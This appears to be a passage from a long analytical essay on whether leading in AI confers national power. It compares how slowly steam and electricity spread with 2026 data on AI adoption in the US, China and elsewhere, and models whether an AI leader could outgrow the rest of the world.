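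The evidence that slow computerisation held Japan back is less clear, because Japanese property and share prices collapsed at about the same time. David Kang, one of the reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and that its governments avoided reforms. Ding answers that Japan's challenge to the United States was real, since its income per head reached about 85% of the American level in the early 1990s, but that doesn't explain why Japan stopped catching up.

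Ding counts Japan as the clearest failure of the leading-sector account, since Japan led the new industries but never became the leading power. A defender of the account could say that Ding picked the wrong industries. American firms such as Intel and Microsoft dominated microprocessors and operating systems and made enormous profits from them. If those were the leading sectors of the 1990s, the account correctly predicted that the United States would stay ahead. This objection is hard to rule out because neither side fixed its list of industries in advance.

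### How long steam took

The evidence on timing is much stronger. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. For any period, the contribution from extra machinery is

steam's share of national income × growth in steam power per worker

Between 1850 and 1870, stationary steam engines earned about 1.2% of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. The falling price of power added another 0.06 points and railways added 0.26, for a total of 0.38.

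| Period | Steam's contribution, % a year | Effect over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.4% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 | 8% |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 | 9% |

Steam raised output per worker by about 1% in the seventy years to 1830 and by about 22% in the next eighty years. Watt patented his engine in 1769, so the main effect came some eighty years after the patent.

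Early steam engines were inefficient. Engines before Watt's burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. High-pressure engines reduced this to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a year of steam power cost as much per horsepower in 1830 as in 1800. Water wheels were often cheaper, and steam didn't supply as much power as water until 1830. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of Britain's steam power.

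These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as factories clustering in cities once they no longer needed to be near a river. Crafts thinks such effects were negligible before 1850 and may have been large afterwards. Counting them would put steam's impact even later.

### How long electricity took

The first power stations for the public opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), quoted in Pethokoukis's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023).

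*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes how factories changed from steam to electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran down from the shafts to the machines. Factory owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts, which saved a little fuel. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, put the machines in the order the work required, and repair one department without stopping the others.

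All this needed a new building, and it didn't pay to knock down a factory that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until big regional power companies replaced small local ones, which took changes in regulation as well as engineering. Electricity's share of factory power passed 50% in 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which had grown by less than 1% a year for three decades, grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, the broad pattern that Ding's account predicts.

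Electricity was only one of the causes. The United States also closed itself to mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70% relative to other prices, which gave employers good reason to use labour more carefully. America had overtaken Britain about twenty years earlier, so electric factories can't explain that change.

Britain's experience fits Ding's theory poorly. Britain built its national grid late but quickly, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. But productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suspect that schooling was part of the reason, since American employers could hire from a large supply of high-school graduates who learned new routines easily. In Ding's theory, skills matter mainly because they help a technology spread. Yet electricity had spread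 about equally far in both countries' factories, and the United States got much more out of it.

### Are the lags getting shorter?

The lag was shorter for computers. Intel sold the first microprocessor in 1971, and American productivity growth picked up in about 1995. That makes the lag around eighty years for steam, forty for electricity and twenty-five for computers. Three cases are too few to support a reliable estimate for AI, though extending the series would give something like fifteen years. David and Wright also warn against predicting a technology's pace from that of an earlier one, because the pace depends on what firms and governments decide to do.

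There is more data on how long technologies take to reach other countries. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They had to estimate most of the arrival dates from the shape of each country's later use. In a simplified form used in later work, the logarithm of a country's use of a technology in year t is

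y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

where τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, the number of years before the technology arrived. Use climbs steeply just after arrival and then flattens, so a curve that is still steep points to a late arrival. The constant a captures how intensively the country uses the technology once it has it.

Countries adopted new technologies an average of 47 years after their invention, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences in adoption timing accounted for at least a quarter of the variation in income per head between countries. Adoption lags were shorter for newer technologies throughout the two centuries, so adoption began speeding up long before the internet. Japan's rapid development from the late nineteenth century coincided with a sharp drop in its adoption lags, though it had invented few of these technologies.

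Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies, including digital ones. They put the average lag at 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and at 15 for those since 2000. The second figure is probably too low because it leaves out countries that the newer technologies haven't reached yet. Even after technologies arrive, developing economies use them about half as intensively as advanced ones, although the gap seems to be narrowing for the newest.

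These lags are averages over mostly poor countries, and great powers adopt technologies sooner. They also measure only how long a technology takes to arrive, which can be decades before it raises productivity. The fall from 50 years to 15 therefore shows that technologies reach countries sooner than they used to, but we can't infer from it how soon AI will make a large country richer.

### What a head start is worth

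Slow diffusion makes a short lead much less valuable, and it is possible to say roughly by how much. Economists usually draw the spread of a technology through an economy as an S-shaped curve:

share using it = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the year in which half the economy uses it and k is the speed. Suppose two countries each need 20 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, but one starts a year earlier. Then k is 2 ln 9 / 20, or 0.22, and the gap between the countries is never more than k/4, or about 5.5 percentage points.

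Now suppose that both countries reach 10% adoption on the same day, but one takes 20 years to reach 90% and the other takes 30. The gap between them grows to about 25 percentage points. Added up over all the years, the faster country's advantage equals about five years of full use, compared with one year for the country with the one-year head start.

On these assumptions, being better at adoption is worth about five times as much as having the technology a year before anyone else. This is the best argument for Ding's view when the lead is a matter of months. It requires diffusion to be slow, but it doesn't depend on his reading of the three cases.

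### Industrialisation and the Opium Wars

Technology can still change the ranking of states. In 1982 the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's share of world manufacturing, counting both factories and handicrafts.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 29.8% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
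| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |

The early figures for China are rough, because nobody recorded how much cloth Chinese households wove, but the direction of the change isn't in doubt. In a century and a half, China went from being the world's largest manufacturer to a minor one, and Britain, with a small fraction of China's population, took its place for a while.

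China's share fell mostly because other countries grew. Bairoch estimates that Chinese output fell by about 40% between 1830 and 1900, while world output almost tripled. If Chinese output had held steady, its share would still have fallen from 30% to about 10%. The drop in output had its own causes, including cheap foreign cloth and the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, in which perhaps 20 million people died.

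The First Opium War is the hardest case for the view that a technology must be widely adopted before it brings power. Britain went to war in 1839 after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. It sent a fleet of sailing warships, a few steamers and eventually about 20,000 troops. One steamer, the *Nemesis*, an iron ship built in 1839 for the East India Company, could go up shallow rivers against the wind and tow the big warships. In 1842 steamers helped the British get up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where they could block the canal that carried grain to Beijing. China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars.

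When Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, China probably still manufactured about twice as much as Britain, going by Bairoch's figures for 1830 and 1860. Steam had raised British output per worker by only 3 or 4% since 1760, so Britain won before steam had done much for its economy. Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a few superintelligent systems could be decisive before anyone has deployed them widely, and the war supports his argument better than he usually gets credit for.

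Steam was only one reason Britain won the war. Most of the guns were on sailing ships, and Britain had spent more than a century building up its navy and the taxes to pay for it. The *Nemesis* came from a shipyard near Liverpool that could draw on local ironworkers and engine-makers, the kind of skill base Ding writes about. Britain gained trade and territory but not control of China. It needed a second war, fought with French help from 1856 to 1860, to force China to accept foreign diplomats in Beijing, and the Qing dynasty ruled until 1912.

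Early invention explains the start of the longer shift in the table, and adoption explains the rest. Britain's share rose fivefold by 1830 because of machines that its own inventors had built, most of them driven by water. But the United States and Germany, which had started with British technology, gained the most after 1860. China also tried to adopt this technology. It bought steamships and built modern arsenals from the 1860s, but did little to mechanise the rest of its economy, and in 1895 it lost a war to Japan, which had gone much further. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, find that differences in adoption lags explain much of the income gap that opened in the nineteenth century, while differences in how intensively countries used the technologies explain much of the divergence in the twentieth.

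Britain imposed terms on China 73 years after James Watt patented his steam engine. It matched China's manufacturing output about 90 years after the patent, and its share of world manufacturing peaked after about 110. Twenty years after that peak, the United States had a larger share than Britain.

### How much weight three cases can bear

Ding told the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he began by looking at past industrial revolutions for lessons about AI, and found that the evidence went against the standard account. This is a good way to form a theory, but it means the theory is being tested on the same three cases it came from. A theory with no merit would have a one in eight chance of picking the winner in three two-way contests, and a better one when the theorist has already seen the results.

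The coding also leaves a lot of room for choice. Steam and electricity are the usual examples of general-purpose technologies, but steam came too late to explain Britain's early rise, and electric factories came too late to explain America's. Ding uses mechanisation and interchangeable parts instead. Both choices are defensible, but the list of candidates is long, and David and Wright were already worried in 1999 that economists were identifying more technological revolutions than could plausibly have happened.

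Drezner also complains that nobody can tell beforehand which technologies will become general-purpose, so the theory explains the past without helping anyone plan. Ding replies that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many fields mention a technology in their patents. This worry seems small for AI, since few people now doubt that it has uses in most industries.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also writing in the collection by Drezner and colleagues, ask for a definition of good training institutions that doesn't depend on knowing who succeeded. Ding accepts the point. The institutions in his cases range from evening lectures to computer science degrees and have their function in common. He has some evidence from outside the three cases, including a statistical comparison of software training and the spread of computers across many countries. This evidence supports the link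 between skills and adoption, but it can't show that adoption decides which great power becomes the strongest.

A weaker version of the theory holds up against these objections. Wide adoption looks necessary for a lasting economic lead, but it clearly isn't sufficient for power. If it were, small countries that adopt new technologies early would have power over large ones.

### Could AI supply the missing skills?

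Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is unlike any earlier technology because it might do much of the work of putting itself to use, a question that could matter more than all the others. Factories waited decades for electricity partly because so few people knew how to design an electric factory, and engineers had to work out the details in one industry after another. AI might do this work itself if a model can write software, reorganise a firm's records and teach the staff. A country needs twenty years to train a generation of engineers, but it can run another hundred thousand copies of a model as soon as it has the chips. Ding's published response to Wei and Solingen does not address their question.

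There are other reasons to expect a faster spread this time. Schneider suggested to Ding that modern economies already have national markets and a venture capital industry looking for technologies to finance. In a later paper on AI as a general-purpose technology, Crafts argued that the essence of the industrial revolution was a new method of invention, which sped up technical progress in the long run. If AI makes research more productive, it could also speed up technical progress, and steam's small direct contribution would be a poor guide to AI's effect.

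Lack of skill was only one of the reasons factories were slow to adopt electricity. Owners also had old plants that still made money, power companies needed new rules, and managers had to give up a familiar way of organising work. An AI system can quickly design a better factory, but the owner of the old one still has to decide to stop using it, and regulators, unions and nervous customers will have some say too. These obstacles are not a reason to expect AI adoption to take forty years, as factory electrification did, and how much time AI saves will vary by industry.

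If the objection is right, it weakens Ding's forecast more than his theory. He thinks the United States is better placed than China in AI because it has a wider base of people with software skills. But if AI models supply those skills, any country that can get a good model would have them too, and America's advantage in engineers would matter less. Access to models and the chips to run them would become more important.

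Faster adoption would also make the advantage from a short lead larger but briefer. If adoption went from 10% to 90% in four years instead of twenty, a one-year head start would produce a gap of up to 27 percentage points, compared with 5.5 before. A gap that large between two great powers would give the lagging government good reason to worry. But the total advantage over time would still equal one year of full use, because the rival would also catch up faster. The leader would have this advantage for only a few years, so it would have to use that time to win something its rival couldn't take back, as Britain did in 1842, or to start growing at a rate the rival could never match.

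## How fast is AI spreading, and does the leading country adopt it fastest?

The spread of AI can mean that people gain access to it, use it, reorganise their work around it, or produce measurably more because of it. In mid-2026 nearly one working-age person in five used generative AI, the kind that writes text and code or makes pictures. The United States still ranked only 21st in use. Few employers seem to have reorganised work much around AI, and national productivity figures show hardly any effect.

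### Do the countries that build AI use it most?

Access to AI depends partly on infrastructure. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 90% of people in the Global North, roughly the rich countries, are online, but only 66% in the Global South. Politics also limits access. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China.

Microsoft also publishes the widest comparison of use. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed the measure, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. It is based on anonymous data that Microsoft's systems collect, adjusted for differences in the devices people own. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) gives most of the figures below. China's figure is from the first quarter.

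| Country | Share using generative AI, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 49.9% |
| France | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Germany | 32.3% |
| World | 18.8% |
| China | 16.4% |

The countries that build the most AI models are not the ones that use AI most. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and all of Europe three, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Yet Ireland and France are far ahead of the United States in AI use, and China ranked 69th in the first quarter, level with Guatemala and Peru. National income is a better guide to use, since Misra and colleagues found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP.

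South Korea overtook the United States in AI adoption partly by using American models. In the first half of 2025, its adoption rate was 25.9%, just behind the US rate of 26.3%. A year later, it was more than seven percentage points ahead. Microsoft attributes the rise to government policy, a craze for cartoon pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, and big improvements in how well OpenAI's models handle Korean.

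The United States does better on Anthropic's Economic Index, which comes closer to measuring how much people use AI. The index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with average use scores 1. In the September 2025 edition, the United States scored about 3.6, slightly behind Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, while Singapore scored 4.6 and Israel 7. But the index covers only one company's product, which is especially popular with programmers and isn't sold in China.

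The number of AI users matters for national power, as well as their share of the population. About 73 million Americans, a third of the working-age population, use AI, roughly ten times as many as in the Emirates. Even by Microsoft's low estimate, China has about twice as many users as the United States.

### What American surveys count

The Census Bureau asks American firms every two weeks whether they use AI. Between 17% and 20% said they did from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter, and Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports one in four. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

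These percentages count every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but the share was 32% when firms were weighted by employment.

Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. Many people may be using chatbots at work even though their firms would report no AI use to the Census Bureau.

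The reported share of firms using AI rose from about 9% in mid-2025 to 18% at the end of the year, but some of that increase came from a new survey question, so comparisons with older figures can mislead. In November 2025 the bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether they used it in any business function, according to the same Federal Reserve note. A restaurant that uses AI only to write its advertisements could reasonably have answered no before the change and yes afterwards.

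The share has risen by about seven percentage points in the year since the change. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve and keeps this pace, American firms will take about ten and a half years to go from 10% to 90%, much faster than steam or electricity spread. That estimate is rough, because it assumes a starting share of 18%, and 17% would give nine years while 19% would give twelve and a half. At this speed, a country half a year behind on the same curve would never trail by more than about five percentage points.

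Surveys are much less informative about whether firms have reorganised their work. In late 2025 the European Central Bank asked more than 5,000 firms how intensively they used AI. According to CFR's *AI’s Economic Winners*, 33% used it infrequently, 31% moderately and only 7% significantly. The adoption rate is therefore 71% if any use counts, but 7% if only significant use does. Comparing the 71% with the American 25% doesn't show that Europe is ahead, because the two surveys differ in their questions and samples.

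Financial results have changed even less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said American productivity had been growing faster for several years but did not credit generative AI, whose effects "we haven't really started to see".

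### China's two numbers

The Chinese government reports far wider use of generative AI in China than Microsoft does. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), citing the official China Internet Network Information Center, puts the number of users at over 700 million by June 2026, about half the population. Microsoft's percentage implies about 160 million.

Microsoft's figure is probably much too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the company's coverage is limited in parts of China and excludes AI built into other software. Microsoft also estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the Chinese market in late 2025, but the Chinese analytics firm QuestMobile counted more monthly users for ByteDance's chatbot Doubao than for DeepSeek at the time. Both can be right only if Microsoft's data miss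 most of Doubao's users.

The official number is also a poor measure of how deeply people use AI. According to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026), 76% of users ask AI questions, but only 32.5% use it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides. The newspaper also reports that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers use AI. The closest American figure is probably Bonney and colleagues' 32%, which gives large firms more weight but covers every industry. By this rough comparison, the two countries are about level.

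The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, in CSET's translation, calls for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027, with a target of 90% for 2030. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* points out that the plan doesn't explain how to measure penetration. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could get much of the way to these targets as people replace their old phones, without any factory changing how it works.

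The plan still reflects a real priority, since Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. But officials with a 70% target also have a reason to report success, so an independent survey of Chinese firms would be more useful than another official total. Without one, nobody can say with confidence whether the United States or China uses AI more widely.

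### Why productivity lags behind use

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain the delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When firms redesign their procedures and retrain their staff around a new technology, they are investing, but accountants mostly treat the spending as a running cost, and national statistics miss much of what it creates.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. It takes ten of them off production for two years to prepare the business for AI. Output falls to 90 with the same staff, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten people are building something valuable. When they finish, the company makes 120 units. Measured productivity then jumps by a third, which appears in the statistics as a gain in efficiency, though much of it is the return on two years of unmeasured investment. On a graph, productivity dips and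 then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied partly on share prices to estimate the hidden investment that went with computers and software, because investors valued firms that owned computers at far more than the equipment had cost. With that investment counted, the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. McElheran and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used data from before ChatGPT and found that manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive at first, as in the example, and that older firms lost most.

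Under the J-curve theory, a technology that will transform the economy at first looks the same in the productivity statistics as one that never will, because both cost money and show no gain. Share prices may not reliably distinguish the two during an investment boom. Powell's remark is therefore only weak evidence against large gains later, but the J-curve is not evidence that they will come. The theory also implies that a country whose firms reorganise early may look less productive than its rival for a few years.

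### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate progress in AI methods from the later stages of building useful products, adopting them, and slowly adapting organisations and laws. Methods can improve in months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades because people and institutions set the pace of those stages.

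Part of their argument is that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Their example is a tool that the American company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test the next such tool slowly, however capable it is.

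Some of the best evidence that AI is spreading fast comes from Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they found that 39% of American adults under 65 were using it less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took two years to reach about 20%, and the personal computer took three. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, while a chatbot is free on a phone people already own. They also point out that, in the same survey, AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

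The European firms surveyed by the central bank most often named a lack of AI skills as the barrier to wider use, followed by trouble fitting AI into their existing systems. AI coding agents can help with both, for example by writing the software that connects an old booking system to a new model.

Software developers have adopted AI agents quickly since the essay appeared. Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2026 counts completed code contributions involving agents on GitHub, the main site where programmers share their work. These rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, about 28 times as many. Code uploads overall rose by 78% in a year. These figures measure activity, and some of the new code may be bad or useless. Still, such rapid growth in less than a year fits poorly with a forecast that AI will take decades to spread.

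In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 7% of subscribers and fewer than 1% of free users had been using its reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after the first one came out. Most people never selected them. GPT-5 then began switching to reasoning automatically, and the shares quickly rose to 24% of subscribers and 7% of free users. This episode supports both sides, because the public had barely used a major advance for months, but the developer removed much of the obstacle with one change to the product.

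After twenty months, the essay holds up well on company profits and national productivity but badly on programming. Programmers can test an agent's work in seconds and undo it if it fails. A hospital can't do that with a diagnosis, and a bank can do it only partly with a loan. AI will probably spread quickly where work is easy to check and slowly where mistakes hurt people or break the law. Twenty months is too short to test a forecast about decades, but long enough to show that AI won't spread at the same speed throughout the economy.

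### Chinese models inside American companies

Companies also adopt AI from other countries, as American companies have done with Chinese open-weight models. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees attribute this to the models' low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and find that no American open-weight model competes at the price and performance customers want (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

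Some well-known American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Cursor, an American coding tool whose maker SpaceX agreed to buy for $60 billion, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, Slashdot reports.

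The chairs picked companies they knew to be using Chinese models, so these examples don't show how common the practice is. Spending figures can't show it either, because Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing. According to the report, much of the use is hard to track.

The report compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash's estimate that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system would take six months supports the comparison, and also suggests that agents won't make such work instant. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing does, though it depends on China for the next version. The report also notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate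 terms.

The committees also accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models. If they are right, a capability can originate in an American model, pass into a Chinese one, and then be used to answer Airbnb guests in the United States, so it makes little sense to assign that capability to one country.

A lead in building models therefore gives a country a smaller lead in using them, as long as its rivals' firms can buy or download something nearly as good. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and reorganising a company usually takes longer. The builder of a closed model still keeps the profits, the first use of anything it hasn't released, and the option of cutting customers off. A developer that gives its model away keeps much less. For example, the labour that Airbnb saves by using the Chinese model Qwen adds to American rather than Chinese productivity.

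## Could the leading country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that grew much faster than the rest for long enough would eventually produce most of the world's output. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could gain Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage this way, without attacking anyone. He thinks it probably could, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Davidson calls the essay speculative and sets aside whether rivals would attack before they fell too far behind.

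He considers two ways the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Its growth could keep speeding up, or it could seize resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space.

### Why accelerating growth matters

Suppose the leader's economy grows at a steady rate g, and a follower goes through exactly the same growth τ years later. The leader's output divided by the follower's is then

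e^(gτ)

where e is about 2.718. This ratio never changes. At 3% growth, a follower one year behind is always about 3% smaller.

Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do nearly all work. An economy could then spend its output on building more workers, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. He illustrates this with hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to output:

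Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, and k sets how strongly output raises growth. At time T = 1/(kY₀) the equation gives infinite output. A real economy would run into physical limits first, so the equation can describe only the approach to that date. If the follower is τ years behind on the same path, the ratio is

1 + τ / (T − t)

which grows without limit as T approaches. With a one-year delay, the leader is 3% larger when T is 33 years away, twice as large when T is a year away, and 13 times as large when it is a month away.

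The answer depends on whether growth is steady or accelerating. If both countries grow at the same steady rate, a head start keeps the leader ahead by a fixed percentage, which is small when the head start is short. When growth accelerates, the leader gains more and more over the same length of time, so it can become overwhelmingly larger even if the time gap between them never widens.

In Davidson's example, one country's economy is 50% larger than another's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large as the other's.

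But the 14-year figure comes from the difference in size between two economies that develop separately. The lead in AI models is about six months. To fit seven doublings into six months, output would have to double every 26 days. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks may be possible at the limits of technology, but he expects that soon after AGI arrives, physical capital will take about a year to double. At that pace, a six-month lead would make the leader's economy only about 41% larger than the follower's.

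### Trade, copying and space

The first of Davidson's four objections to his own argument is that countries trade, so the size of a trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest kept trading with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

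Davidson thinks AI could plausibly take the United States past half of world output. He says Britain's share rose eightfold around the industrial revolution, and calculates that a similar rise would put the American share at about 72%. The comparison is weak because the British figures run from 1500 to 1900. He also says the United States and its main allies already produce just over half of world output. That is true at market exchange rates, but at purchasing power parity they produce well under half.

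No country is self-sufficient either. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to learn to make the chip-printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Davidson replies that a leader might accept even losing two-thirds of its output if its economy would soon be doubling every year. It could also threaten to stop trading in order to get better terms.

Davidson finds the objection about copying the most convincing. Countries that are behind can copy physical products as well as AI models, for instance by taking apart any robot they can buy. To stop them, the leading country's government would have to ban many sales that would make the country richer, while its companies competed to make those sales. Davidson thinks such bans are most likely if the United States and its allies extend their chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries. They could also happen if a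 small group seized power in a coup and wanted dominance more than prosperity. In the first case, a bloc rather than a single country would outgrow the rest, and its members would still have to share power.

The last objection is that some members of the bloc might later leave the others behind. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, so partners might refuse to form the bloc at all. Davidson doubts this risk would deter a single country, whose government can prevent a breakaway, or a bloc with a strong shared ideology.

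Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country might outgrow the rest of the world by claiming resources in space. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. It could gain more if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out, but Davidson leaves open whether that is possible. Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Growth would eventually slow as technology reached its limits, and followers would then catch up, unless the leader had already taken most of the solar system.

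### How fast a country's share can rise

A country can also reach half of world output without accelerating growth, as long as it grows faster than everyone else for long enough. If its share is s and it grows at g₁ a year while the rest of the world grows at g₂, the time it needs is

T = ln((1 − s) / s) / ln((1 + g₁) / (1 + g₂))

The table starts from a share of 25% and assumes that the rest of the world grows at 2%.

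| Leader's growth | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 57 | 170 |
| 7% | 23 | 69 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 13.6 |

If the rest of the world reaches 30% growth two years after the leader, the leader's share of world output rises from 25% to about 35% and then levels off. If the others take only six months, it levels off at 27%. A rise to 35% would be one of the largest shifts in modern economic history, and it would look larger still on Beckley's index, which squares GDP, but other countries would still produce almost two thirds of world output.

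### How much growth could AI add?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses published forecasts to build scenarios for world growth, ranging from 2.19% a year to Aschenbrenner's 30% or more.

The lowest figure comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on that work, about 14%. This gave a gain in total factor productivity of at most 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to automate less than a quarter of the tasks AI could help with. He took the cost savings from experiments with early AI tools, so his estimate reflects what those tools could do.

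Later estimates are mostly higher. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of Acemoglu's inputs in 2024 and got about 0.7 percentage points a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also reviews an OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth a year in the countries most exposed to AI, and a Penn Wharton projection that GDP will be just 1.5% higher by 2035. According to CFR, Anthropic estimated in late 2025 from records of how people use Claude that existing models could add 1.8 points a year.

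*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to new experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. In those experiments, each year of progress in frontier models cut task time by 8%. Assuming that automation stays profitable, the paper uses this figure to estimate a productivity gain of 20% over ten years, about thirty times Acemoglu's estimate.

The next table shows how each estimate would change a country's share of world output if it started at 25%. The calculations treat productivity gains as gains in output and assume that no other country benefits from AI, so they greatly overstate the likely shift.

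| Estimate | Gain from AI | Leader's share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% in ten years | 25.1% |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% by 2035 | 25.3% |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 25.8% to 27.5% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year | 26.3% |
| Anthropic | 1.8 points a year | 28.5% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% in ten years | 28.6% |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% growth, against 2% elsewhere | 79% |

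Of these estimates, only Aschenbrenner's implies that the leader's share would rise by four percentage points or more. The argument that a country could outgrow the rest of the world therefore depends on explosive growth, which most economists don't expect.

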